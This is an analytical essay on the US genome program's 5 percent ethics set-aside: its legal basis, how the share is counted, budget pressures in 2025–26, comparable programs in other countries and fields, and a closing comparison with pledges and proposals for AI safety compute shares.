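Critics have long complained that ELSI research is too speculative. In the early 1990s, for example, the program paid for studies of inheritable genetic changes and genetic enhancement that many scientists thought fanciful. An ethicist who studies the "implications" of a technology has to guess how people will use it, and a frightening guess attracts more attention than a dull one. Dolan and colleagues report the worry that such "ethics hype" misinforms the public, leads to bad policy and turns people against promising research.

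Boyer and McEwen reply that the research people dismissed as most theoretical has often been the most influential. Their example is the early studies that now inform the debate over CRISPR, a method that makes it much easier to edit genes. It is a good example, but they selected it, and they don't say how many speculative projects led nowhere. The reviewers of 2000 acknowledged that a few of the earliest grants had produced little identifiable benefit. Some waste is unavoidable when researchers prepare for a technology that doesn't exist yet, so failed guesses are a weak objection. A stronger objection is that lawmakers may treat a guess as a finding, as Caulfield and colleagues thought had happened with discrimination.

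The other complaint is that the program encouraged genetic exceptionalism. Clinical geneticists said that ELSI researchers dwelt on the dangers of genetic information and made it look uniquely frightening, which could itself cause stigma. Pathologists made the same complaint about the stored-tissue recommendations.

The question of which genetic findings to share with patients came up again after 2010, when doctors began reading whole genomes and finding risks they had not been looking for. Some ELSI researchers wanted to limit which of these findings doctors passed on. Some clinicians thought they had a duty to tell patients about anything that might matter medically, whether or not the patient wanted to know. The two sides worked in the same research consortium and, according to Boyer and McEwen, reached "a 'truce' of sorts." The two groups' data and legal analysis later contributed to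 changes in the American College of Medical Genetics' recommendations.

Some ELSI scholars defend the program by arguing that genetics enthusiasts did more to create genetic exceptionalism by exaggerating how far genes determine health. They have a point, since politicians and scientists who promised that the genome would transform medicine gave the public reason to see genetic information as special. But this doesn't clear the program, which could have exaggerated the dangers while the enthusiasts exaggerated the benefits.

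The ELSI researchers' record on special rules for genetic information is mixed, since the working group came to support such rules after its own task force had argued against them. The set-aside also encourages treating genetics as a special case, because scholars who want its money have to write about genetics even when the underlying problem is the privacy of all medical records or the price of all health insurance.

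### Judging the program

Officials have often wanted the research to show more direct results. After the genome project ended, NHGRI's *Ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI)* called for focused research that "directly informs policies and practices." The geneticist Wylie Burke, who led the writing of the cancer group's advice on follow-up care and then ran the University of Washington center, thinks this is the wrong standard. In *The translational potential of research on the ethical, legal, and social implications of genomics* (2015), she and colleagues from seven of the centers concluded that it would be a mistake to require ELSI programs to demonstrate a direct impact on policy.

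Burke (2014) explains why in *Translating "ELSI" into Policy*. Policymakers have to weigh many things besides evidence, and whether they act often depends on chance and timing. Much policy comes from outside government, for example when a review board approves a consent form or an insurer decides to pay for a test. Burke would judge researchers on the quality of their work and how well they communicate it. She suggests judging the program as a whole by whether policymakers cite the research, whether ELSI researchers take part in policymakers' deliberations, and whether the work produces new concepts and draft policies.

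Burke depended on the program's money, so she had an interest in this. But she had helped write some of its most influential recommendations, so she would have done well under the test she rejects. Her argument is convincing for individual researchers. Nobody should rate a good 1995 study of discrimination lower because the House of Representatives did not vote until 2007. Scholars who needed a policy change to keep their grants would also be tempted to pick easy targets and overstate their findings.

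The argument is less convincing for the whole program, because NIH promised Congress policy options in 1991 and taxpayers can reasonably ask what they got. Burke's measures are also too easy to satisfy. Officials can cite a study to support a decision they had already made, and a researcher can sit on a committee that nobody listens to. Dolan and colleagues agree with Burke about direct impact, but they add that the funder must make clear who is responsible for turning research into something policymakers can use. This has become harder. By 2026 the genome center had lost its communications staff and could not update its website, according to its advisers.

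A fairer test would start from decisions instead of publications. An evaluator would list important decisions about genetics before looking for the program's influence, then find out for each one whether the program had already paid for relevant research, whether the people deciding knew about it, and why they followed or ignored it. Former directors and official reviewers have mostly started from successes and worked backward, which can make the 1996 guidance look like an achievement by leaving out the 1998 decision that undid much of it.

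The evaluator would also need a comparison, such as cholesterol screening, which had no ethics set-aside. If doctors handled consent, counseling and privacy about as well in that screening as in genetic testing, the program probably made less difference than its histories suggest.

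## 1993 to 2026: the five percent law and how the share is counted

Since 1993, the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act* has guaranteed the ELSI program a share of the genome center's budget, so reviewers have been able to criticize the program without putting its money at risk. The act also dealt with fetal tissue research, women in clinical trials and scientific misconduct. NIH had already raised the program's share to 5 percent before the act passed, so the act made an existing practice compulsory.

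### What the law requires

The act gave the genome center the purpose of working out the structure and function of the human genome, and listed six activities within that purpose. The first five include planning the project, funding research and training scientists. The sixth is reviewing and funding proposals on "the ethical and legal issues associated with the genome project," including legal issues about patents.

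Two provisions later, the law sets the minimum share. Out of the money Congress appropriates each year for the center's purpose, the director "shall make available not less than 5 percent" for the sixth activity. The requirement is now in section 285s of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, and its wording has hardly changed. In 2007 Congress renumbered the section and replaced "Center" with "Institute."

The law sets no ceiling, so the director may spend more than 5 percent. It also sets no penalty for spending less and doesn't require a yearly report on the share.

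The law's list of qualifying purposes covers ethical and legal issues but doesn't mention social ones, although the program's name does. The genome center has read the list broadly, and pays for surveys of patients, training and a good deal of social science. The law also still refers to the "genome project", which finished in 2003. Congress left that phrase alone when it amended the section in 2007, which suggests that it expected the funding to continue, though an opponent could argue that the duty lapsed when the project ended.

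The director can waive the five percent minimum for a year by certifying to one House and one Senate committee that too few ethics proposals meet two legal requirements. Research on people must be approved by an institutional review board. Proposals must also pass peer review, which under a different part of the 1993 act requires a majority of the reviewers to recommend the proposal. The director therefore can't use the waiver just because they think the money would do more good in a sequencing laboratory.

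The 5 percent minimum covers ethical and legal issues together, but the waiver mentions only proposals on ethical issues. Since the law doesn't divide that share between the two, it is unclear how much a director who used the waiver would still have to spend on legal research.

It seems unlikely that any director has used the waiver. Dolan and colleagues mention no such certification in their history of the program. There was also no obvious shortage of proposals. In fiscal 1995, for example, the program turned down more than four in five applications. The best case for a waiver would have been the applications' low quality. Reviewers for NHGRI found in 2000 that ELSI proposals had consistently scored lower than other NIH proposals. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of judging a project that might combine genetics, law and anthropology, especially when NIH assembled a new panel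 each time. But a proposal with a mediocre score can still pass review, and a director would have had to defend the claim of a shortage to Congress.

### The money since 1990

The ELSI program at NIH started with $1.57 million in fiscal 1990, or 2.6 percent of the $59.5 million NIH genome budget, although Watson had promised 3 percent. Officials were probably already taking the percentage of a smaller total, since the two agencies' 1990 plan described the share as a part of the center's grant money.

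By the end of fiscal 1999 NIH had spent more than $58 million on ELSI research and education, and the Department of Energy about $18.2 million, according to the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group's *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* (2000). The 1993 law never applied to the Department of Energy, which chose to reserve 3 percent of its genome project funds and later closed its program. This is weaker evidence for putting a set-aside into law than it seems, because the department's share came from its genome project funding and would have shrunk to nothing when the project ended even if a statute had required it. The NIH program survived partly because NIH's genome center did.

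The yearly amount at NIH grew quickly at first and then much more slowly. It was $18.5 million in the mid-2000s, about $18 million in 2013, $18.9 million in 2016, about $22 million in 2020 and $23.53 million in 2023. Before adjusting for inflation, the 2023 amount is 15 times the 1990 amount but only 27 percent more than the amount in the mid-2000s. Consumer prices have risen by more than half since the mid-2000s, so the program could fund less research in 2023 than almost 20 years earlier.

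The law sets ELSI funding as a percentage of the genome center's budget, so the funding can grow as the budget does. Between 2016 and 2023 Congress raised the center's appropriation by 28 percent, and ELSI funding rose by 25 percent.

For fiscal 2018, the president requested $399.6 million for the genome center, about a quarter less than it had the year before. Congress gave it $556.9 million, according to NHGRI's budget request, *Congressional Justification FY 2025*. If Congress had accepted the president's figure and the center had spread the cut evenly, the ELSI program would have had about $15 million that year instead of $21 million, and the director would still have complied with the law.

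Most of the money still goes to research and training that researchers propose themselves, which received 71 percent of the set-aside in 2023, according to NHGRI. Another 22 percent went to projects the center started, including the ELSI research centers and ELSIhub, a website that collects work in the field. ELSI studies inside larger genomics projects received 3 percent.

### Five percent of what

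The law's "5 percent" is hard to check because official documents differ on which budget the percentage is taken from. The ELSI program's leaflet describes the set-aside as at least 5 percent of the genome center's extramural budget. The center's request to Congress for fiscal 2025 describes it as at least 5 percent of the "research budget," which could also include research in the center's own laboratories.

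The difference is large. In fiscal 2023 the genome center had $660.5 million and spent 73 percent of it on extramural research, 20 percent on its own laboratories, and 7 percent on management and support.

The shares that Dolan and colleagues published for 2018 to 2021, between 5.1 and 5.4 percent, are shares of extramural research. Dividing the same ELSI budgets by the whole appropriation gives much lower figures:

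| Fiscal year | ELSI budget | Extramural research | ELSI share of extramural | Whole appropriation | ELSI share of whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $21 million | $391 million | 5.4% | $556.9 million | 3.8% |
| 2019 | $21 million | $405 million | 5.2% | $575.6 million | 3.6% |
| 2020 | $22 million | $430 million | 5.1% | $606.3 million | 3.6% |
| 2021 | $23 million | $437 million | 5.3% | $615.8 million | 3.7% |

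The ELSI budgets are rounded to the nearest million, so each share could be off by about a tenth of a percentage point. Over the four years, 5 percent of the whole appropriation would have been almost $118 million, but the program got $87 million. The choice of denominator therefore cost it about $31 million, more than a year's funding.

The statute's wording supports the larger total. It refers to the amounts appropriated for the center's general purpose, which the center's own laboratories also serve. The activities the statute lists include planning and public communication, which are not grants. Congress also appropriates the center's money as a single sum, without separating out grants.

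The case for taking the 5 percent from the smaller total, extramural research, rests mostly on history. In 1990 the agencies had promised a share of grant money, and Congress was probably writing that promise into law rather than enlarging it. The center's own laboratories were only getting started in 1993, so the two readings differed less then than they did later. Congress also did not change the wording in 2007. This is a reasonable defense of the center's practice, but it depends on what Congress meant, because the 5 percent provision does not include the word "extramural."

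In fiscal 2023, the set-aside was not exactly 5 percent even of extramural research. The center's budget tables put extramural research at $481.3 million, and 5 percent of that is $24.1 million, but the set-aside was $23.5 million, or 4.9 percent. The center probably excludes some spending before calculating the 5 percent, possibly the $17.7 million it gave to small businesses under a separate set-aside required by Congress. Without that money in the total, the ELSI share is 5.1 percent.

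### The "Genomics and Society" line

The center's budget tables don't have a line for the ELSI program. The closest is "Genomics and Society," which was $32.7 million in fiscal 2025. This was 6.8 percent of extramural research, 5.3 percent of all research and just under 5.0 percent of the whole appropriation. Treating this line as the set-aside would make the center appear comfortably above the five percent floor on the narrow reading and almost exactly at the floor on the broad one.

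But the line holds more than ELSI grants. NHGRI says its program lines combine extramural and in-house money, and its description of this one includes the Social and Behavioral Research Branch, a group of NHGRI's own scientists. In fiscal 2023, the latest year with a published figure for both, the line was $34.4 million and the set-aside was $23.5 million, so nearly a third of the line was outside the set-aside.

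The 2023 figures can therefore produce six different percentages:

| Denominator, fiscal 2023 | "Genomics and Society" line ($34.4 million) | ELSI set-aside ($23.5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Extramural research ($481.3 million) | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| All research ($616.0 million) | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Whole budget ($660.5 million) | 5.2% | 3.6% |

The highest figure is twice the lowest, and each is calculated correctly. The set-aside is the better numerator because the law requires money for proposals, and the center's own scientists don't compete for ELSI grants. Some of their work may well be useful ELSI research, but counting it would let a director meet the legal minimum by relabeling staff research as ethics. That would leave less money for outside scholars, who have more freedom to criticize the center.

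### The threat to the total

In 2025 and 2026 the program came under more strain than at any time since the working group broke up. The first threat was a White House proposal to merge the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) itself into the National Institute of General Medical Sciences for fiscal 2026, according to NHGRI's budget page.

A merger would have undermined the ELSI floor, which applies only to money that Congress appropriates for the genome center's purpose. If that money had been combined with a larger institute's budget, officials would have had to decide how much of the total counted as genome money before they could calculate 5 percent of it. The existing rule would have been very hard to enforce, though Congress could have written a new one.

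Congress kept the center separate. It appropriated $663.2 million for the center for fiscal 2026, the same amount as for 2023, so the budget was worth less after inflation. Carolyn Hutter, the acting director, presented the 2026 figure to the center's advisory council in May (Hutter, 2026, *Director's Update*).

For fiscal 2027 the White House dropped the merger from its figures and requested $620 million for the center, a cut of 6.5 percent. The request included $30.8 million for "Genomics and Society." If ELSI grants make up the same share of that budget line as in 2023, they would get about $21 million, roughly the same as in 2018.

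### Staff the floor did not cover

The second danger was to the people who run the program. On April 2, 2025, the health department's mass layoffs eliminated the genome center's entire communications office. Zachary Utz, who looked after the center's historical archive, described the closure in Contingent Magazine's *The Losses*. The archive, which held about half a million pages of documents, was part of that office and closed too, and by June 2025 the public could no longer use it.

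The year before, Undark's investigation of the project's DNA donors had depended on help from the archive's staff. No law protected the archivists' jobs, although the ELSI program's budget was safe.

The floor didn't protect the program's own staff either. In 2023 the division that runs it had eight employees, and the center's budget tables list them under management and support, outside the set-aside. A director could dismiss all eight and still make 5 percent available for proposals. Nobody would then be left to explain the grants to applicants, bring research teams together or get their findings to officials, as the staff had done well with cystic fibrosis.

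Without the communications office, the program has become harder to find. By May 2026 the center could no longer update its website and didn't know whether it would keep it. According to NHGRI, the program's advisers suggested asking professional societies to email their members, holding informal "office hours" for applicants, and publishing the program's research priorities in journals.

The program had spent three decades building a community of scholars. Its advisers thought it "imperative" for the center to tell researchers that it valued their work and still had money for it. They also wanted trainees to get help finding jobs that didn't depend on federal funding.

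### Grants and topics

The grants continued. In May 2026 the center's staff asked its advisory council to support renewing the calls for ELSI proposals with minor changes. The plan, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), covers four areas: how researchers design genomic studies, how doctors use genomic data, what people believe about genomics, and how institutions deal with it. Large projects could last up to five years, and exploratory ones up to three. The plan explicitly invites legal, economic and moral analysis, which the reviewers of 2000 had found too little of.

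ELSI kept its own calls for proposals while the center was cutting back on topic-specific calls, which is a good sign for the program. In August 2026, Hutter (2026) told researchers in *Inside Extramural* that the center was making these cuts as part of an NIH-wide effort to simplify funding, and that they should apply through general calls. The law probably helps explain why ELSI kept its own, because a director who has to spend 5 percent on one subject needs a reliable supply of proposals about it.

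The center used to release most grant money year by year, but in 2025 and 2026 it increasingly committed the full amount at the start, partly because it had fewer staff to manage grants. If it does this with ELSI grants, a four-year project costing $400,000 a year will take $1.6 million from a single year's set-aside. The program could then afford fewer new projects for the first few years, while it is still paying for older ones year by year. The five percent floor would not prevent this, because it only requires a minimum amount of spending.

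The law also lets the center choose the subjects, as long as they concern ethical or legal issues. In its request for fiscal 2025, NHGRI described a particular focus on communities that medical research had left out or mistreated. The 2026 plan doesn't mention that focus and says only that researchers should involve communities "where appropriate." Hutter wrote that researchers must give a scientific reason for studying a particular population. Meanwhile, the program's advisers complained that universities were treating research on health disparities very differently from one another because NIH had not given them clear definitions.

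A new administration is entitled to change research priorities, and some scholars will be able to continue the same work by describing it differently. But a director could stop funding a whole line of criticism and still comply with the law by spending the money on easier subjects. The program had the same weakness in the 1990s.

The floor's protection could also weaken if researchers stopped applying. A scholar who hears about canceled grants, finds an outdated website and can't tell whether a subject is still acceptable may reasonably work on something else. If enough scholars did, a director could truthfully certify that too few ethics proposals had passed review, and the 5 percent requirement would not apply that year. There is no sign that this has happened, but the waiver would apply even if the government had caused the shortage.

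## 2000 onward: similar shares in other countries and technologies

Funders in several other countries adopted the American idea that a genomics program should pay for research on its own social effects, and a few also adopted the percentage. When the European Union began funding such research in 1994, it replaced "implications" with "aspects," which turned ELSI into ELSA. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij explain in *Adapt or perish?* (2014) that "implications" suggested that science comes first and its social effects follow. The new name also let European researchers distance themselves from an American program that some considered too favorable to genomics.

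### The Netherlands and Norway

In 2001 the Dutch government gave genomics research €189 million and set aside 4 percent of it, about €7.6 million, for studying ethical, social, economic, psychological and legal questions, according to Dolan and colleagues. This list is broader than the one in the American law. From 2004 the Netherlands Genomics Initiative, which ran the program, spent 5 percent of its budget on such work. Some of the money went to projects that scholars proposed themselves, as at NIH. The rest paid for a new Centre for Society and Genomics, which had €25 million for research, communication and education and ran about 50 projects.

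The Dutch center worked much more closely with scientists than most American grantees did. Nearly all its projects involved one of the initiative's 15 other genomics centers. Zwart and colleagues, who belonged to the Dutch ELSA community, argue that this collaboration made criticism more precise and up to date, especially when scientists could respond to a draft. They concede that it also gave the scientists a say in which problems the ELSA researchers took up. The American program had a similar weakness.

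The Dutch share did not become permanent. By 2014 the center's funding was about to run out, and the national research council had started a different program that required partnerships with industry. The US Department of Energy's share had ended in a similar way.

From 2002 to 2014, Norway's research council ran a separate ELSA program for biotechnology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology, while its large technology programs also paid for some ELSA research out of their own budgets. *Institutionalising ELSA in the moment of breakdown?* (Forsberg 2014) describes a conference in December 2012 at which researchers heard that the separate program would not continue. The council told them that the program had helped them get started and that they now had to organize themselves.

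After that, the researchers depended mainly on 2 to 5 percent of two technology programs and on general funds for the humanities and social sciences. The biotechnology program had about 213 million kroner a year and the nanotechnology program 92 million, so the share came to between 6 and 15 million kroner a year, a range too wide to guarantee the researchers much funding.

Forsberg, who had helped organize the conference, worried that the technology programs would treat ELSA research as an addition to the "real" research, and that their boards might use it to help innovation projects along without maintaining the skills the field needed. ELSA researchers also had to persuade natural scientists and companies to take them on as partners, whereas an American scholar could apply to NIH without partners. Still, the ELSA funding within the technology budgets outlasted the separate program.

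### Canada's condition on projects

Genome Canada, a nonprofit partly funded by the federal government, requires each large applied project it funds to include research on the ethical, environmental, economic, legal or social side of the work, led by a named person (Howley, Haas and colleagues, 2025, *The expanding global genomics landscape*). It has funded such research since 2000, longer than the Dutch, Norwegian or British programs lasted.

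The condition ensures that every large project has somebody responsible for these questions, but it doesn't set a budget for them. A project leader who saw the requirement as a formality could presumably meet it by spending very little. The condition also ties the research to projects that Genome Canada has already decided to fund, which makes it a poor way to study whether the money should have gone elsewhere. Genome Canada has also funded some independent studies, which partly makes up for this.

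Howley and colleagues compare seven national genomics programs, and the only percentage they report for ethics research is NHGRI's 5 percent. The other programs mostly build ethics into particular projects. In England, for example, ethics staff on a study of genome sequencing for newborns developed its consent model and changed the language used to describe it. Most of Howley's team work for the programs they describe, and they list activities rather than measure results. But their comparison suggests that paying for ethics research spread further than reserving a fixed share for it.

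### Britain's separate funder

The British government's social science funder, the Economic and Social Research Council, paid for a network of genomics centers from its own budget. The network cost £12.5 million, according to *Genomics in the UK* (Banner and Suk, 2006). It had three research centers, a survey of public attitudes, and a Genomics Forum in Edinburgh meant to connect researchers with scientists, officials and the public. The network took no money from genome scientists, and the head of a sequencing program did not have the final say on its grants. This gave it nearly the independence that critics of the American program had wanted in the 1990s.

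One would expect such a network to ask harder questions, and there is some evidence that British researchers did. Banner and Suk, writing for the Forum, surveyed 129 British projects in the winter of 2005. The subjects included the politics of genetically modified food, genetic weapons, police use of the national DNA database, trends in DNA patents and the business of genomics companies. British researchers were studying the economic and commercial questions that reviewers had found largely missing from the American program.

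The comparison is rough because some of the 129 projects had other funders, such as the Wellcome Trust (a large medical charity), and because British universities already had several groups of sociologists who studied science. The survey also shows only that the British asked a wider range of questions. Finding out whether they reached more critical conclusions would require comparing British and American studies of the same subject.

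Banner and Suk were dissatisfied with the range. They thought the Human Genome Project had shaped the agenda in Britain too by grouping ethics, law and social science together, and that bioethics had dominated that agenda. They also warned that a focus on immediate policy questions could crowd out broader ones, such as how genomics changes people's understanding of themselves. Even a funder outside genomics can prefer research that looks useful to officials.

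The Forum worked to get research to people who could use it, which Hanna had found missing from the American program. Frow (2009), in *A Forum for ‘Doing Society and Genomics’*, describes how this worked in plant genomics, the part Frow ran. The Forum first asked three senior plant scientists and a government conservation adviser what they wanted to know, then held workshops that drew more than 100 people. Afterward, one member of the steering group hired a social scientist, and another spent a week at the Forum and began writing an article with researchers from three of the network's centers. Frow called the work modest in ambition, and these results are modest too, but they are concrete changes in what people did.

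The council stopped funding the network after about a decade. Berry (2013), in *EGN Conference 2013*, reported that the Forum would close and that the research centers planned to continue at their universities, two of them with broader subjects. By then, 89 doctoral students had finished their degrees in the network (Genomics Forum, 2013). The council's chief executive said it would take years to know how successful the investment had been. The council then paid for an evaluation with three case studies per center, but the project's page, CRFR's *Impact evaluations of genomic centres*, still lists its publications as "to follow." The British arrangement kept genome scientists from controlling the money, but the researchers depended on a single funder as much as the Americans did.

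### Nanotechnology and brain research

American officials considered setting aside a fixed percentage of nanotechnology funding to study the technology's risks, but decided against it. The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on materials so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. One worry was that tiny particles might harm people or the environment in unfamiliar ways. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, some advocates wanted a set percentage of the initiative's money, or a separate agency, for research on these risks.

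The president's council of science advisers called such proposals "misguided." They feared that a set-aside could draw money away from research on "beneficial applications and on risk," presumably meaning studies that serve both purposes. For instance, research on how a particle moves through the body can help scientists both design a drug and judge whether the particle is toxic, so it is hard to assign to one budget. The advisers also concluded that nanotechnology raised no unique ethical concerns, which resembles the objection to genetic exceptionalism.

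Safety research grew anyway, from $37.7 million in fiscal 2006 to $109.9 million in 2012. This is good evidence that a funder can nearly triple such spending without a fixed share. Outside pressure contributed to the growth, however. The National Research Council called for more safety research in 2006, without saying how much more, and consumer groups were raising concerns about nanomaterials in sunscreen and clothing.

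Later reviews were more critical of what the money achieved. The president's advisers praised the growth but found "a lack of integration" between the safety research and the information policymakers needed. They also asked for a strategy for research on social effects, with defined outcomes and a way to evaluate them. Hanna had made much the same complaint about the ELSI program, which did have a fixed share, so neither arrangement solved the problem of getting research to policymakers.

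"Responsible development" is now one of the initiative's five budget categories, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). A budget category lets outsiders see what agencies spend, but it doesn't require any spending. The National Academies' 2025 review of the initiative focused on laboratories and equipment, and none of its six main recommendations was about safety or ethics.

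NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2013 to develop tools for studying the brain, has no legal minimum for ethics either. NIH still appointed a group of neuroethics advisers and has funded research grants on the subject since 2017. But by then NIH had more than 25 years of experience with ELSI grants, and the genome program had trained many of the people who could advise on neuroethics or apply for the money. So we can't tell from the BRAIN Initiative what NIH would have done without the genome set-aside.

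### Responsible research and innovation

From about 2010, European funders began replacing ELSA with "responsible research and innovation." Its best-known advocate was René von Schomberg, a European Commission official trained in philosophy. He wanted scientists, companies and the public to discuss the aims of a technology while they could still change it, and to treat ethical values as design requirements. Engineers would build privacy protection into a product, for example, instead of waiting for an ethicist to object to the finished version.

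The approach responds to the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change early, before anyone knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and companies depend on it and changing it is expensive. Von Schomberg thought ELSA had treated ethics as a set of restrictions, and said the new approach treated it "as a stimulus, not as an obstacle."

Zwart and colleagues called this a caricature of ELSA, whose researchers had long tried to get involved early and work with the people affected. They thought the real change was economic. European governments wanted research to produce jobs and competitive products, and hoped that discussing ethics at the start would mean fewer controversies later. Companies therefore got a much larger role. In the Netherlands, one call for proposals under the new approach listed the eligible issues and the questions researchers had to address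 for each.

An expert report for the European Commission described one option in which all EU research programs would apply criteria for responsible innovation, with no new funding for the subject. This is nearly the opposite of a set-aside, because every scientist would share the responsibility but nobody would have dedicated funding to investigate a problem that the scientists preferred to ignore.

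The EU's Horizon 2020 program, which ran until 2020, had a sub-program for responsible innovation and also made it a theme across all its research. The theme covered public engagement, open access to publications, gender, ethics and science education. A project could do well on several of these without anyone asking whether its technology might do harm.

Britain used a similar approach for synthetic biology, in which researchers redesign organisms or build biological parts from scratch. *UK synthetic biology centres tasked with addressing public concerns* (Shapira and Gok, 2015) reports that a research council required every new center it funded in the field to include responsible innovation. In *Taking roles in interdisciplinary collaborations* (2015), social scientists who had worked with synthetic biologists described having to keep switching between roles, some of which they had not chosen,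 depending partly on who held power in the project. Their account supports Zwart and colleagues' fear that researchers who depend on their partners' goodwill will find it harder to criticize them.

Horizon Europe, which followed Horizon 2020 in 2021, has no separate sub-program for responsible innovation. The older label, ELSA, has survived better than its critics expected. Dutch researchers now study artificial intelligence in "ELSA labs," although *What's Economics Got to Do with It?* (2025) finds that there is still little agreement on method three decades after the label appeared.

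### Percentage, source and placement

Most of the shares that funders fixed were between 2 and 5 percent. Dutch genomics, Norwegian nanotechnology and the human genome are unlikely to have all needed about the same proportion, so funders probably copied the American figure, which Watson had named without an estimate. Funding proposals still copy it. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (2025) proposes that 5 percent of funding for geoengineering research, which studies deliberate ways to alter the climate, go to research on its ethical, legal and social implications. It departs from the genome project's model by asking for independent research, citing the philosopher Philip Kitcher's criticism that a program inside the project could not be truly independent.

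A fixed percentage had little to do with which programs lasted. The Dutch had one and their center still lost its funding, while Genome Canada has required social research for many years without one. What happened to the funder seems to have mattered more. A share of a temporary program's budget ends when the program does, and a separate funder can move on to another subject, as the British and Norwegian councils did.

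Who paid the researchers and where they worked affected the research in different ways. British researchers, whose main funder had no stake in genomics, covered more of the commercial and political questions that NIH had neglected. Dutch researchers inside the genomics program knew the science better and could get scientists to respond, but had less control over what they studied. An outside body should be able to combine these advantages by paying researchers to work alongside scientists. The British Forum did something like this on a small scale.

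None of these cases shows what a fixed percentage does on its own, because the programs that had one also differed from the others in size, period, subject and management, and several countries copied one another. Norway offers the best chance of a fair test. For several years its research council funded ELSA work on the same technologies both through a separate program and through a share of the technology budgets. An evaluator could compare the subjects, conclusions and later use of the two sets of projects.

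## 2023 to 2026: the set-aside as a model for AI safety shares

An AI safety share is a fixed percentage of AI spending, computing power or staff that is pledged or demanded for safety work. Since 2023, researchers and commentators have asked for a quarter or a third, far more than the 5 percent set aside for genome ethics. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it then had to safety work.

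### The genome project as a "playbook"

In an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lilian Coral recommended the genome project as a model for AI. The heads of AI companies had compared the dangers of AI to nuclear war, and Coral thought this encouraged countries to hoard the technology. Coral saw the genome project as a "playbook" for cooperation instead. Congress had put $3.8 billion into it, and the countries involved had agreed to release DNA sequences within 24 hours. Coral wanted Congress to fund a similar effort in AI, with an international consortium and a public language model that anyone could build on.

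Ethics research was a small part of this argument. Coral credited the ELSI program with mitigating the ethical and legal concerns about sequencing, which is more than the record supports. Congress passed its main law against genetic discrimination five years after the project ended, and that law still doesn't cover life insurance. Coral described the 5 percent as a requirement in one place and as a maximum ("up to 5 percent") in another, but federal law makes it a minimum. The article proposes no percentage for AI, so it supports public investment that includes ethics research rather than a fixed share.

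People who want fixed shares for AI safety have mostly used models other than the ELSI program, such as nuclear power. ELSI is still a useful comparison because it has more than 30 years of results, while OpenAI's pledge had problems within a year.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Compute is computing power, mostly from specialized chips that AI researchers need for experiments and their colleagues want for other work.

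The team got far less compute than OpenAI had promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said the company never allocated the promised share. The team had to compete for compute in the company's ordinary budget. Managers reassessed that budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and the team lost its only advocate with enough influence to win arguments over compute, though one of Kahn's sources said the shortages had started earlier. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

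OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team, and that the company was still upholding it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute." But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. It described its work on the safety of existing products as additional, so counting that work toward the 20 percent would change the pledge.

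It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, because nobody had settled how to measure it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last schedule, the company could give safety very little until the middle of 2026 and still keep the pledge. To check, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how it had used its chips since.

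The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to compute OpenAI had already secured, whereas the ELSI program's money grew with the genome budget. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of its 2023 compute equals 2.5 percent of its 2026 compute.

### Proposals for other shares

Three months after OpenAI's pledge, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, was signed by several of the field's best-known scientists and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They justified the third by calling it comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but the two would be comparable only if roughly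 another third of the budget went to neither. Like Watson, they did not calculate how much money the research needed.

The call is not binding, and the best public figure from a developer is far below the proposed share. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company discussed reserving resources for safety, but the 6 percent figure is an estimate of past use, not a commitment.

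Anthropic chose to report compute partly because outsiders can check it. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). It also warned that the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The warning is fair, but it is also convenient for a company reporting a low number. A share of salaries might be larger, but outsiders would find it harder to verify because one researcher can split their time between safety and capabilities.

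In November 2026, the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposed that developers give safety 25 percent of their compute once a model scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what AI models can do, and more as scores rose. GPT-6 Astra, a leading public model that fall, scored 169. ptd based the 25 percent on nuclear plants, which often spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety. That is a reason for the number, but a weak one, because a nuclear builder is mostly paying for equipment that engineers already know how to make, while much of the money for AI safety would go to looking for methods that may not exist.

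Other proposals limit capability research, which makes models more powerful, without setting a share for safety. In the blog post *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI progress by a year. They thought a year was probably too little and wanted governments to use it to prepare something more durable. In their illustration of a somewhat looser cap, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute. Customers get 32 of the 45 percentage points this frees and safety research gets only about 7, so a cap can slow a developer down without adding much safety research.

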